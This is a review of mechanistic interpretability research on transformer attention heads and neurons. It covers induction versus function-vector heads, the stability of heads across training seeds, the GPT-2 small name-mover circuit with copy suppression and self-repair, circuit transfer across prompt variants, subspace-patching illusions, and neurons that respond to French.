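Literal copying cannot complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because the right answer, "Cairo", does not appear in it. Two research groups had found that some heads write a vector that represents the task, in this case naming the capital. Adding this function vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

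To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task and measured how much the score of the right answer rose:

FV(h) = score(right answer, shuffled prompt with h replaced) − score(right answer, shuffled prompt).

In seven models, the top 2 percent of heads for induction and the top 2 percent for function vectors had no head in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But in most models, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some of the capacity for function vectors.

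Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by sparing the top 2 percent of one kind of head while ablating the other. They tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, whereas ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating either kind had similar effects.

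The token-loss difference showed the opposite result, with induction heads mattering more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly in the largest ones. Olsson and colleagues' ablation results therefore still hold for the quantity they measured, but it was a mistake to expect that quantity to track how well a model learns a task from examples.

The category of induction heads may be too broad. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. Models use the whole-word heads for tasks such as translating a word, and the single-token heads for copying nonsense. Ablating the single-token heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Olsson and colleagues' translating head scored 0.85 for prefix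 matching but only 0.20 for copying, so it may have been a whole-word head.

### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many of the final function-vector heads had scored high for induction early on and then lost that behavior, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

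They offer two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone, which the head stops performing once it can do something more useful. Or the head may do both jobs, and its induction score falls because its attention now serves several purposes. The ablations count against the second explanation, since function-vector heads with low induction scores were important on their own. The stepping-stone explanation also doesn't cover every case, because some function-vector heads never scored high for induction.

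Şahin and colleagues tested the developmental link by interfering with training. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and its predecessor had occurred together earlier in the text, so the model gained nothing from learning to copy it. This excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens. At step 5,000, their 1-billion-parameter model completed repeated random sequences with 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5 percent, so the drop in copying was not due to training on fewer tokens.

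They then gave the models 34 tasks of the "Cairo" kind. At the end of training, average accuracy was 19.5 percent for the model discouraged from copying and 20.6 percent for the normal one. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded cases where this happened, the model discouraged from copying did better, at 22.1 percent against 15.1 percent. Function-vector heads also formed in the model discouraged from copying.

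A model therefore does not need a sudden increase in induction heads before it can learn tasks from the prompt. It is still unknown whether function-vector heads could form without any induction heads, because the altered training made induction heads fewer and weaker but did not eliminate them. The main comparison also used one seed per condition.

The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads depends on how a model is built as well as on its size. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with one that grew deeper during training by duplicating its layers, and with one that runs a block of layers twice. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the other two models than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained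 important. In the model that grew, most strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong before the duplication.

### Attention patterns in 1,210 retrained models

A head can "return" in three senses. A head is stable if that particular unit keeps its function as training continues. A type of head is stable if every trained model has some head with that function, wherever it is. An algorithm is stable if the same steps happen in the same order, whichever heads perform them. One kind of stability does not guarantee another. For example, GPT-2 has induction heads by the behavioral definition, but if they work by shifting positions, the type is stable across models and the algorithm is not.

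Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in all their models with more than one layer, so the type is stable in that sense, but they trained each model only once. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained 26 architectures with different seeds. They trained 24 small architectures, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 50 times each, and two versions of GPT-2 small 5 times each.

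Because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, they matched heads by their attention patterns. They took a head i in one model and compared its attention weights with those of every head j in the same layer of a second model, using the cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts. They kept the best match, repeated this for all the other retrained models and averaged the results. In symbols, the stability of head i in model m is

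S_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{n≠m} max_j [ (1/|P|) Σ_p cos(A_i^m(p), A_j^n(p)) ],

where N is the number of trained models, P the set of prompts and A(p) a head's table of attention weights on prompt p, written out as one long vector. If the best matches in three other models are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the head's stability is 0.7.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The other 8-layer and 12-layer models were also least stable around the middle. The dip persisted when Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match any head in any layer, so it was not simply due to roles moving between layers.

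High scores are easier to get in early layers than in middle ones. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble other heads in the same layer, while heads in the middle are more distinctive. A head with many near-copies is easy to match, and the formula lets several heads share the same partner. Part of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect how specialized those heads are.

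Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer text, but the measure itself probably contributes, because even unrelated heads look more alike on short prompts. For example, if one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first, their patterns agree only at the first two positions. Their cosine similarity on a prompt of n tokens is therefore 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

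Bali and colleagues trained each architecture with Adam, a standard optimizer, and with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, and the models' ability to predict text hardly changed. Large weights may partly explain the instability, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, though in one 8-layer architecture the correlation was only −0.03.

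The residual stream varied less from seed to seed than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared streams using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two models arrange the same prompts similarly relative to one another and is unaffected by rotating the whole space. They compared heads using the cosine between attention patterns, which is on a different scale, so the size of the gap means little. Even if the stream is stable across seeds, two sparse autoencoders trained on it may find different directions.

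The stability score's main limitation is that it covers only the query-key half of a head. Two heads with the same attention pattern score 1 even if they write different information into the residual stream, and two heads that pass on the same information from different positions could score low. Bali and colleagues also did not test their heads for induction, and their prompts were short, varied passages that probably contain few repeated sequences for an induction head to match. The dip to 0.70 is therefore a reason for caution about middle layers in general, but it does not show that induction heads fail to return.

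### The same time but a different place

Trott studied previous-token heads, one of the two components of the induction circuit, in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. For every head, Trott averaged the attention from each token to the one immediately before it over ten English stories. Heads with a high average are called 1-back heads.

The 1-back heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 percent of the variation in the highest 1-back score across all sizes and seeds. In larger models, these heads appeared slightly earlier and reached a higher peak score. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

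The result supports the idea that this type of head is stable, but Trott measured only attention and notes that the heads' effect on predictions remains to be studied. The curve also shows the highest score of any head at each step, so it would look just as smooth if different heads scored highest at different times.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for a task that sounds more sophisticated. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective determines whether the lamb is meat or an animal. They looked for heads whose attention from the noun to the adjective increased during training as the model's representations of the two senses moved closer to human judgments. In Pythia-14M, the best candidates were L3H1 and L3H2. Ablating their query and key matrices damaged the representations more than ablating those of other heads in the layer.

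Changing the wording showed how narrow these roles were. In "friendly sort of lamb", L3H1 still attended to "friendly", but L3H2 mostly attended to "of", the word just before the noun. When a verb settled the meaning instead, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to it were mostly different ones. Pythia-410M had several heads, including L1H14 and L4H7, that attended to the word that settled the meaning despite all these changes. Ablating six of its best candidates had only a very small effect that disappeared by the last layers, perhaps because so many heads overlap in function.

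In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the adjective increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Trott found this model's 1-back heads in the same two layers. The two studies should not count as independent evidence, because the adjective always came right before the noun in the sentences used for this comparison, and the search may largely have found previous-token heads again.

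The important head could also change within a single run. Ablating L3H1 did more damage than ablating L3H2 early in training, but less later.

### Heads that change while the algorithm persists

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked whole circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads often stopped performing their functions. In Pythia-160m, L4H6 began copying the correct name in the Mary and John task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9, which had been the main head for continuing a series, such as "12" after "11", lost this behavior towards the end of training, just as L11H0 gained it. Despite these changes, the model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

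To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues studied the Mary and John task in more detail. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a final group makes the model more likely to output the remaining name. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads of each type again from their behavior. They then divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could have fed the same next step. For example, if the first ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and the second lowers it by 2.0, the heads account for 60 percent of that step.

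These shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed steady through training, even when particular heads gained or lost a role. The same outline also fitted larger models, with small differences. For example, larger models had heads dedicated to detecting duplicate tokens, but Pythia-160m did not. This is the best evidence here that the algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out change, although with shares near 50 percent, components outside the description still account for much of a step.

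The set of components in a circuit was less stable than the algorithm. Its Jaccard overlap with earlier checkpoints fluctuated, especially in the two smallest models, and on a task that required choosing "he" or "she", the set changed considerably even late in training. Tigges and colleagues caution that their tasks are simple enough for small models and that harder ones may be solvable by several algorithms. They also studied a single model family and did not compare seeds, so their result describes changes within a training run and doesn't show whether circuits differ between runs.

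## The heads that complete a sentence with the right name

Researchers have tested many of the methods described so far on the Mary and John task, partly because the answer is a single word and partly because a detailed circuit for it already exists. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues traced, head by head, how GPT-2 small produces this answer. Later studies have revised their account of some of the heads and questioned how far the circuit extends to other sentences.

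### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other name in 99.3 percent of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The success rate depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model on its own prompts. A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

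To find the heads that carry this out, they started from the logits and worked backwards with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. A head's output normally reaches every later component. Path patching replaces it along a chosen route, such as the one to the logits or to the query of a later head, and leaves the other routes alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. The search produced a circuit of 26 heads, and these classes do the main work:

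| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John", and that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers away from "John" |
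| Name mover (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |

On average, the name movers put 59 percent of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the residual vectors of single names through each head's output-value matrices and then through the unembedding. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The heads therefore copy names indiscriminately, and their attention determines whether they copy "Mary" or "John".

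The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") control that attention through the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched these routes, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads send a token signal, which carries the name and makes the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears, and a position signal, which carries the position of the first "John" and makes them attend less to that position whatever name is there. The position signal has the larger effect.

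The position signal seems to originate in the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in these heads' outputs, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8 percent of that effect. The induction heads still attend to the token after the name's earlier occurrence, so the circuit must be using their output as a pointer to "John" instead of for its usual purpose, predicting that "went" comes next. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded.

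They also left the MLP blocks running as normal. GPT-2 small could still do the task without any single MLP block except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. The circuit therefore explains how heads pass information about names to one another, but not what the rest of the network contributes.

### Faithful but incomplete

Miller and colleagues later showed that the circuit's reported faithfulness of 87 percent depends on the type of ablation. Wang and colleagues themselves recognized a different weakness of the measure. If a model contains two parallel mechanisms that could each solve the task alone, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but leave out half of what the model uses.

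Their test for this problem, completeness, removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares the average logit differences F that remain:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

In the example, let K be the one mechanism that the circuit contains. Without it, the circuit scores 0, but the model still scores 3 because of the second mechanism, so the incompleteness is 3. A complete circuit would have low incompleteness for every choice of K. There are too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled some at random, tried whole classes of heads, and ran a search that built K one component at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible.

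The random sets and the whole classes produced only small gaps. The search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. GPT-2 small can therefore use components outside the circuit, at least when certain others are missing. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of these sets.

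A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads discussed below, was about as faithful as the full circuit. It did worse when whole classes of heads were removed, which is a reason to prefer the full circuit. However, the search for the worst sets of heads to remove found similarly large gaps in both.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score of the right name. They attend to "Mary", like the name movers, but write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss.

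A broader sample of text suggested that L10H7 has a more general role. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It also explains the head's behavior on the Mary and John task. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, and L10H7 suppresses it, though not by enough to change the answer.

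Part of the evidence comes from L10H7's weights. If the head attends to a token, its output should lower that token's logit. For 84.7 percent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head would suppress most. The head should also attend to whatever token the model is currently predicting. When McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, the best-matching key in the vocabulary belonged to the same token 95.7 percent of the time.

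To measure how much of the head these two properties explain, they built a stripped-down version of it. This version responds only to tokens in the text that the model already predicts strongly, and it keeps only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token attended to. Averages replace everything else. With D for the average change in the model's predicted probabilities (the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the share explained is

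1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(head's direct effect removed).

If removing the head's direct effect changes the predictions by 0.100, and stripping the head down to copy suppression alone changes them by 0.023, then copy suppression explains 77 percent of that effect. The measured value was 76.9 percent on average, and 88.1 percent for the 1 percent of predictions where the head mattered most.

The figure covers only what L10H7 adds directly to the logits, which is most of its effect on the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues do not explain what determines how strongly the head acts in a given text, and they offer only hypotheses about why such heads form. Hedging remains one hypothesis because removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The weight analysis also identified two heads in GPT-2 medium, both among the three that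 most strongly suppress the right name on this task. Pythia models showed the behavior more weakly.

The old label was accurate for Wang and colleagues' sentences, where L10H7 does make the right name less likely. But those sentences made a general function look specialized and rather counterproductive. McDougall and colleagues suggest that other components studied on a single task may also have more general functions than they appear to.

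### Why an ablation can understate a head's role

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, expecting the circuit to fail. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated the path patching and found other heads that now wrote "Mary" to the output. They called the eight strongest heads "backup name movers". The label describes their behavior after the ablation. In the intact model, four behaved much like weak name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

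The backup heads are only part of the compensation. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, and the score of "Mary" recovers somewhat for that reason too. With made-up contributions to the logit difference, the two effects combine like this:

| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +4 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −2 | −1 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +2 |
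| Everything else | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The name movers contribute 4, but ablating them lowers the total by only 1 because later heads make up the other 3. Ranking heads by this score would therefore place the name movers far too low. Path patching to the logits avoids this problem by holding the later heads fixed while changing the direct route from one head to the output. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the name movers. An ablation that lets later heads react instead measures how well the model can manage without the component.

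This compensation is known as self-repair. In the example, the negative heads account for 1 of the 3 units recovered. McDougall and colleagues made the same calculation for GPT-2 small, adding up the change in every head downstream of the ablated name movers, and attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to L10H7 and L11H10. The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is ablated, the token it would have suppressed remains a strong prediction, and L11H10 suppresses it instead.

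Backup heads do the opposite of negative heads. They attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. When the name movers stop copying it, backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves. It is less clear which part of the name movers' output they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part that points towards the logit of "Mary", most backup heads hardly changed, so some other part must control them.

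Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. But copy suppression appears in Pythia models trained without dropout, so if copy suppression contributes to self-repair, dropout cannot fully explain self-repair.

### The same task in other words

The circuit tells the two names apart by detecting which one is repeated, so repeating the right name as well might cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself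 cause the errors.

The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues admit that one could have thought of the example without knowing the circuit. They also could not fully explain the model's behavior on it. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the original sentences. The model still chose correctly in about three-quarters of cases, so it must have some way to distinguish two names that both occur twice.

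*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests new wordings more systematically. The study covers four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although not every model could do every task. The researchers wrote several variants of each task, used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, and kept the top 5 percent of edges. They then scored each circuit on the sentences of another variant. The transfer from variant i to variant j fails if

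faithfulness of circuit j on j − faithfulness of circuit i on j

exceeds a noise level, which they estimated by resampling the test sentences. The variants of the Mary and John task reversed the order of the names, used the passive, added a third person, inserted a sentence that repeats the right name, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

| Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way | Total |
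|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John task, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Mary and John task, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Mary and John task, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| All four tasks, all models | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

Circuits transferred both ways in 32 percent of all pairs, including only 3 of the 21 pairs for the Mary and John task and all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence. This difference suggests that a general defect in the method does not fully explain the failures.

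The researchers treat a pair of prompt variants as strong evidence of different mechanisms only if each variant's circuit fails on the other variant. Four pairs meet this standard for this task, and three of them compare names with letters, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on letters, where the letters' own circuit reached 0.83. The letters' circuit scored 0.60 on names, where the names' own circuit reached 0.73. The two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.30, about half of the 0.58 that the researchers report for circuits found on two halves of the same variant. The letters variant changes more than the vocabulary, though. Its prompt ends in "gave a drink to Person", and the word "Person" has already occurred three times, so both candidate letters follow a repeated word.

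The failures in one direction are harder to interpret, because some of the circuits are poor even on their own sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences that mention John first had a faithfulness of 0.85 on passive sentences, compared with only 0.52 for the circuit found on passive sentences. It also scored higher than the variants' own circuits on sentences with three people (0.68 against 0.56) and on those with an inserted sentence (0.89 against 0.56). EAP-IG had evidently not found the best circuit of that size for those variants. A weak circuit may therefore fail on another variant because of a poor search, even if the model processes both variants in the same way.

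High faithfulness does not guarantee a single mechanism either. The same study mixed Mary and John sentences with repeated sequences in equal parts and looked for one circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit scored 0.63 on both, and those scores alone would not have revealed that it covered two different tasks. The circuit found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on the names, and the one found on names alone scored 0.24 on the sequences.

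The proposed remedy is to group the examples before looking for circuits. The researchers computed edge scores for each example, clustered examples with similar scores, and found one circuit per cluster. For the four pairs of name variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, every example was placed in a cluster made up mostly of one variant. However, across all tasks, only four of the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction produced circuits that explained clearly separate sets of sentences. Random grouping produced some separation in two of the seven. Where at least one circuit had transferred, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The clusters are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but they do not establish how many mechanisms a model has.

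### Different connections with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers are too quick to infer different mechanisms from different circuits. A network often has several routes that would work equally well, and a search that removes edges one by one has to keep some and drop others. Slight differences in the data can change which routes it keeps. The experiments mainly use a copying task, in which a model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They do not include the Mary and John task.

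One study varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. It tested five Pythia models with three independent samples per condition and found 75 circuits using ACDC, a method that deletes every edge whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, the overlap was 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within them.

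To find out whether the differences mattered, they began with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges that appeared in one band only. If those edges carry out a computation specific to rare words, say, they should help with rare words and not with common ones. Makou and colleagues measured

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain in accuracy on the edges' own condition.

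In Pythia-1.4b, the extra edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97 percent. The lowest efficiency for any model was 81 percent. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. Edges present in all five were not enough, recovering only 14 percent in Pythia-1.4b. This fits the idea of interchangeable routes, since requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions would discard any route that a single search happened to leave out.

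A third test replaced the residual vector at the final position with one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then produced the other prompt's target. All models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94 percent of the time, and just as often across bands as within them. This is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it looks, because the replacement worked best in layers close to the output, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. The vector there may already contain the answer, so the replacement could succeed even if the model computed the answer differently in each band.

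A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy or answer from a memorized table. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. The same analysis now gave a transfer efficiency of about −6 percent between the rules. It can clearly detect a separation this gross, but they acknowledge that competing mechanisms in a pretrained language model might be harder to detect.

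Another limitation, which matters more for the Mary and John circuit, is that ACDC as used here keeps or removes an edge at all positions at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for two types of prompt, the transfer test would count this as the same circuit. Position is essential in Wang and colleagues' account, because the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and the name movers act at the final "to".

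A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, which also changed only word frequency, gave similar results. The main finding is therefore solid for frequency, but replacing rare words with common ones leaves the structure of the problem intact, whereas adding a third person or using a passive verb does not. The finding also answers only part of the case for different mechanisms in the Mary and John task. The low overlap between the circuits for names and letters proves little on its own, but the two circuits also failed to transfer between conditions, which is the test Makou and colleagues recommend.

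Even in the copying task, some circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer tokens reached 92 percent accuracy on more common ones, but circuits for more common tokens reached only 72 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer tokens had more edges. Size can't explain the one-way failures in the Mary and John task, where every circuit in a given model had the same share of the edges.

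The data-driven study did not compare circuits found on different sentences of the same variant, a control that could help settle the matter. Its noise level accounts for variation in the test sentences, but not in which circuit is found. If two circuits for the same wording often failed on each other's sentences, a failure between names and letters would mean much less. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, circuits found repeatedly for the same band transferred almost perfectly, but they came from a different method.

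Two prompts can also use the same head in different ways. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which a name mover kept its general role across templates of the Mary and John task but carried different internal signals. Whether two lists of components match is therefore a poor guide to whether the computation is the same.

### A direction that works through an unused pathway

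If the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which position to avoid, a single direction might carry that signal, with one end for "avoid the first name" and the other for "avoid the second". The natural test is to patch along that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a unit vector v and activations a (from the source prompt) and b (from the current one), the patched activation is

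b + (v · a − v · b) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the model's answer in exactly the expected way even though the model does not normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

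The third value carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output but is always 0. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the first two, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction v therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, even though the patch left h₃ unchanged. The output changed because the disconnected value differed between the two inputs, and the patch transferred part of that difference to the dormant value.

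An MLP block has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Wang and colleagues had found the layer 8 MLP block, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, unimportant for the task. Makelov and colleagues used an optimizer to find the direction in this block along which patching best changed the model's answer. The source prompt had the two names in reverse order, so a successful patch should make the model prefer "John".

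| What they patched (final position, layer 8) | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Optimized direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Optimized direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of 100 percent would leave the model with no average preference between the names. Patching the optimized direction in the MLP block produces a reduction of nearly 50 percent, which would normally count as a substantial effect. But patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the effect also disappears when the part of the direction that cannot affect the output is removed, which should make no difference if the rest carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the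 patch creates a position signal where the model does not normally use one.

Patching in the residual stream worked much better, which supports Wang and colleagues' account. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction there without optimizing for the answer, by calculating which change to the stream would most shift the name movers' attention between the two names. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5 percent. The position signal therefore seems to lie along a direction in the residual stream rather than one in the MLP block.

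Whether "illusion" is the right word is debatable, because v can be described as carrying the entire output of the three-value network. The hidden activation (x, 0, x) projects to x/√2 on v, and the output weights (0, 2, 1) project to √2, so the contribution along v is x/√2 × √2 = x, which is the entire output. The contributions in the remaining directions cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that v becomes the working direction after a rotation of the hidden space, and that the distinction between working, dormant and disconnected directions is artificial in this example.

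One could defend the MLP direction in GPT-2 similarly by supposing that the block carries two position signals that normally cancel and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but consider it implausible. Their argument implies that such a pair would appear in nearly every MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. A rotation that rescued the direction would also have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. Either way, the patch pushes the block's output outside its normal range, so its success shows what later layers can respond to but not what the block normally passes to them.

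## Neurons and directions for French text

The language of a text affects almost every word in it, whereas the position signal in GPT-2 small matters for one word at the end of one kind of sentence. Labelled examples are also plentiful, because translators have produced the same passages in many languages. Researchers have found neurons and directions that respond to French in several models, and ablating them clearly affects how those models handle French. Their function is harder to identify. A component that is active on French text might help the model process French input or generate French output, or it might do something narrower, such as detect verb endings.

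### A neuron that separates French from other text

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models for more than 100 features. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear probe that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe classifies each input by comparing one neuron's activation with a threshold, so a good score links the feature to a particular neuron. A probe with access to thousands of neurons could score well by combining weak signals from all of them.

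For languages, they used proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage, trained the probe to tell whether the passage was French, and scored it on new passages with

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

TP is the number of French passages the probe identifies, FP the number of other passages it labels as French, and FN the number of French passages it misses. Suppose the test contains 100 French and 100 Spanish passages. A neuron that responds to all of them has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. A neuron that responds to half of the French passages and nothing else has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67, so only the separate precision and recall scores show whether a neuron's role is broader or narrower than the label.

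A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average activation on French passages, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on every token as well. The neuron they present was active almost exclusively on tokens in French text. They suggest that such neurons help the model interpret tokens that occur in several languages, such as "on", which is a pronoun in French and a preposition in English.

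Setting the neuron to zero on every token raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French passages by 8 percent on average and hardly changed its loss on text in other languages. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating a single neuron raised the French loss by only 0.2 percent. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large one has many more places to store the same information.

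The French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues still consider it monosemantic, but they stress that this is hard to prove, because it requires a definition of French that covers such cases and a search through billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

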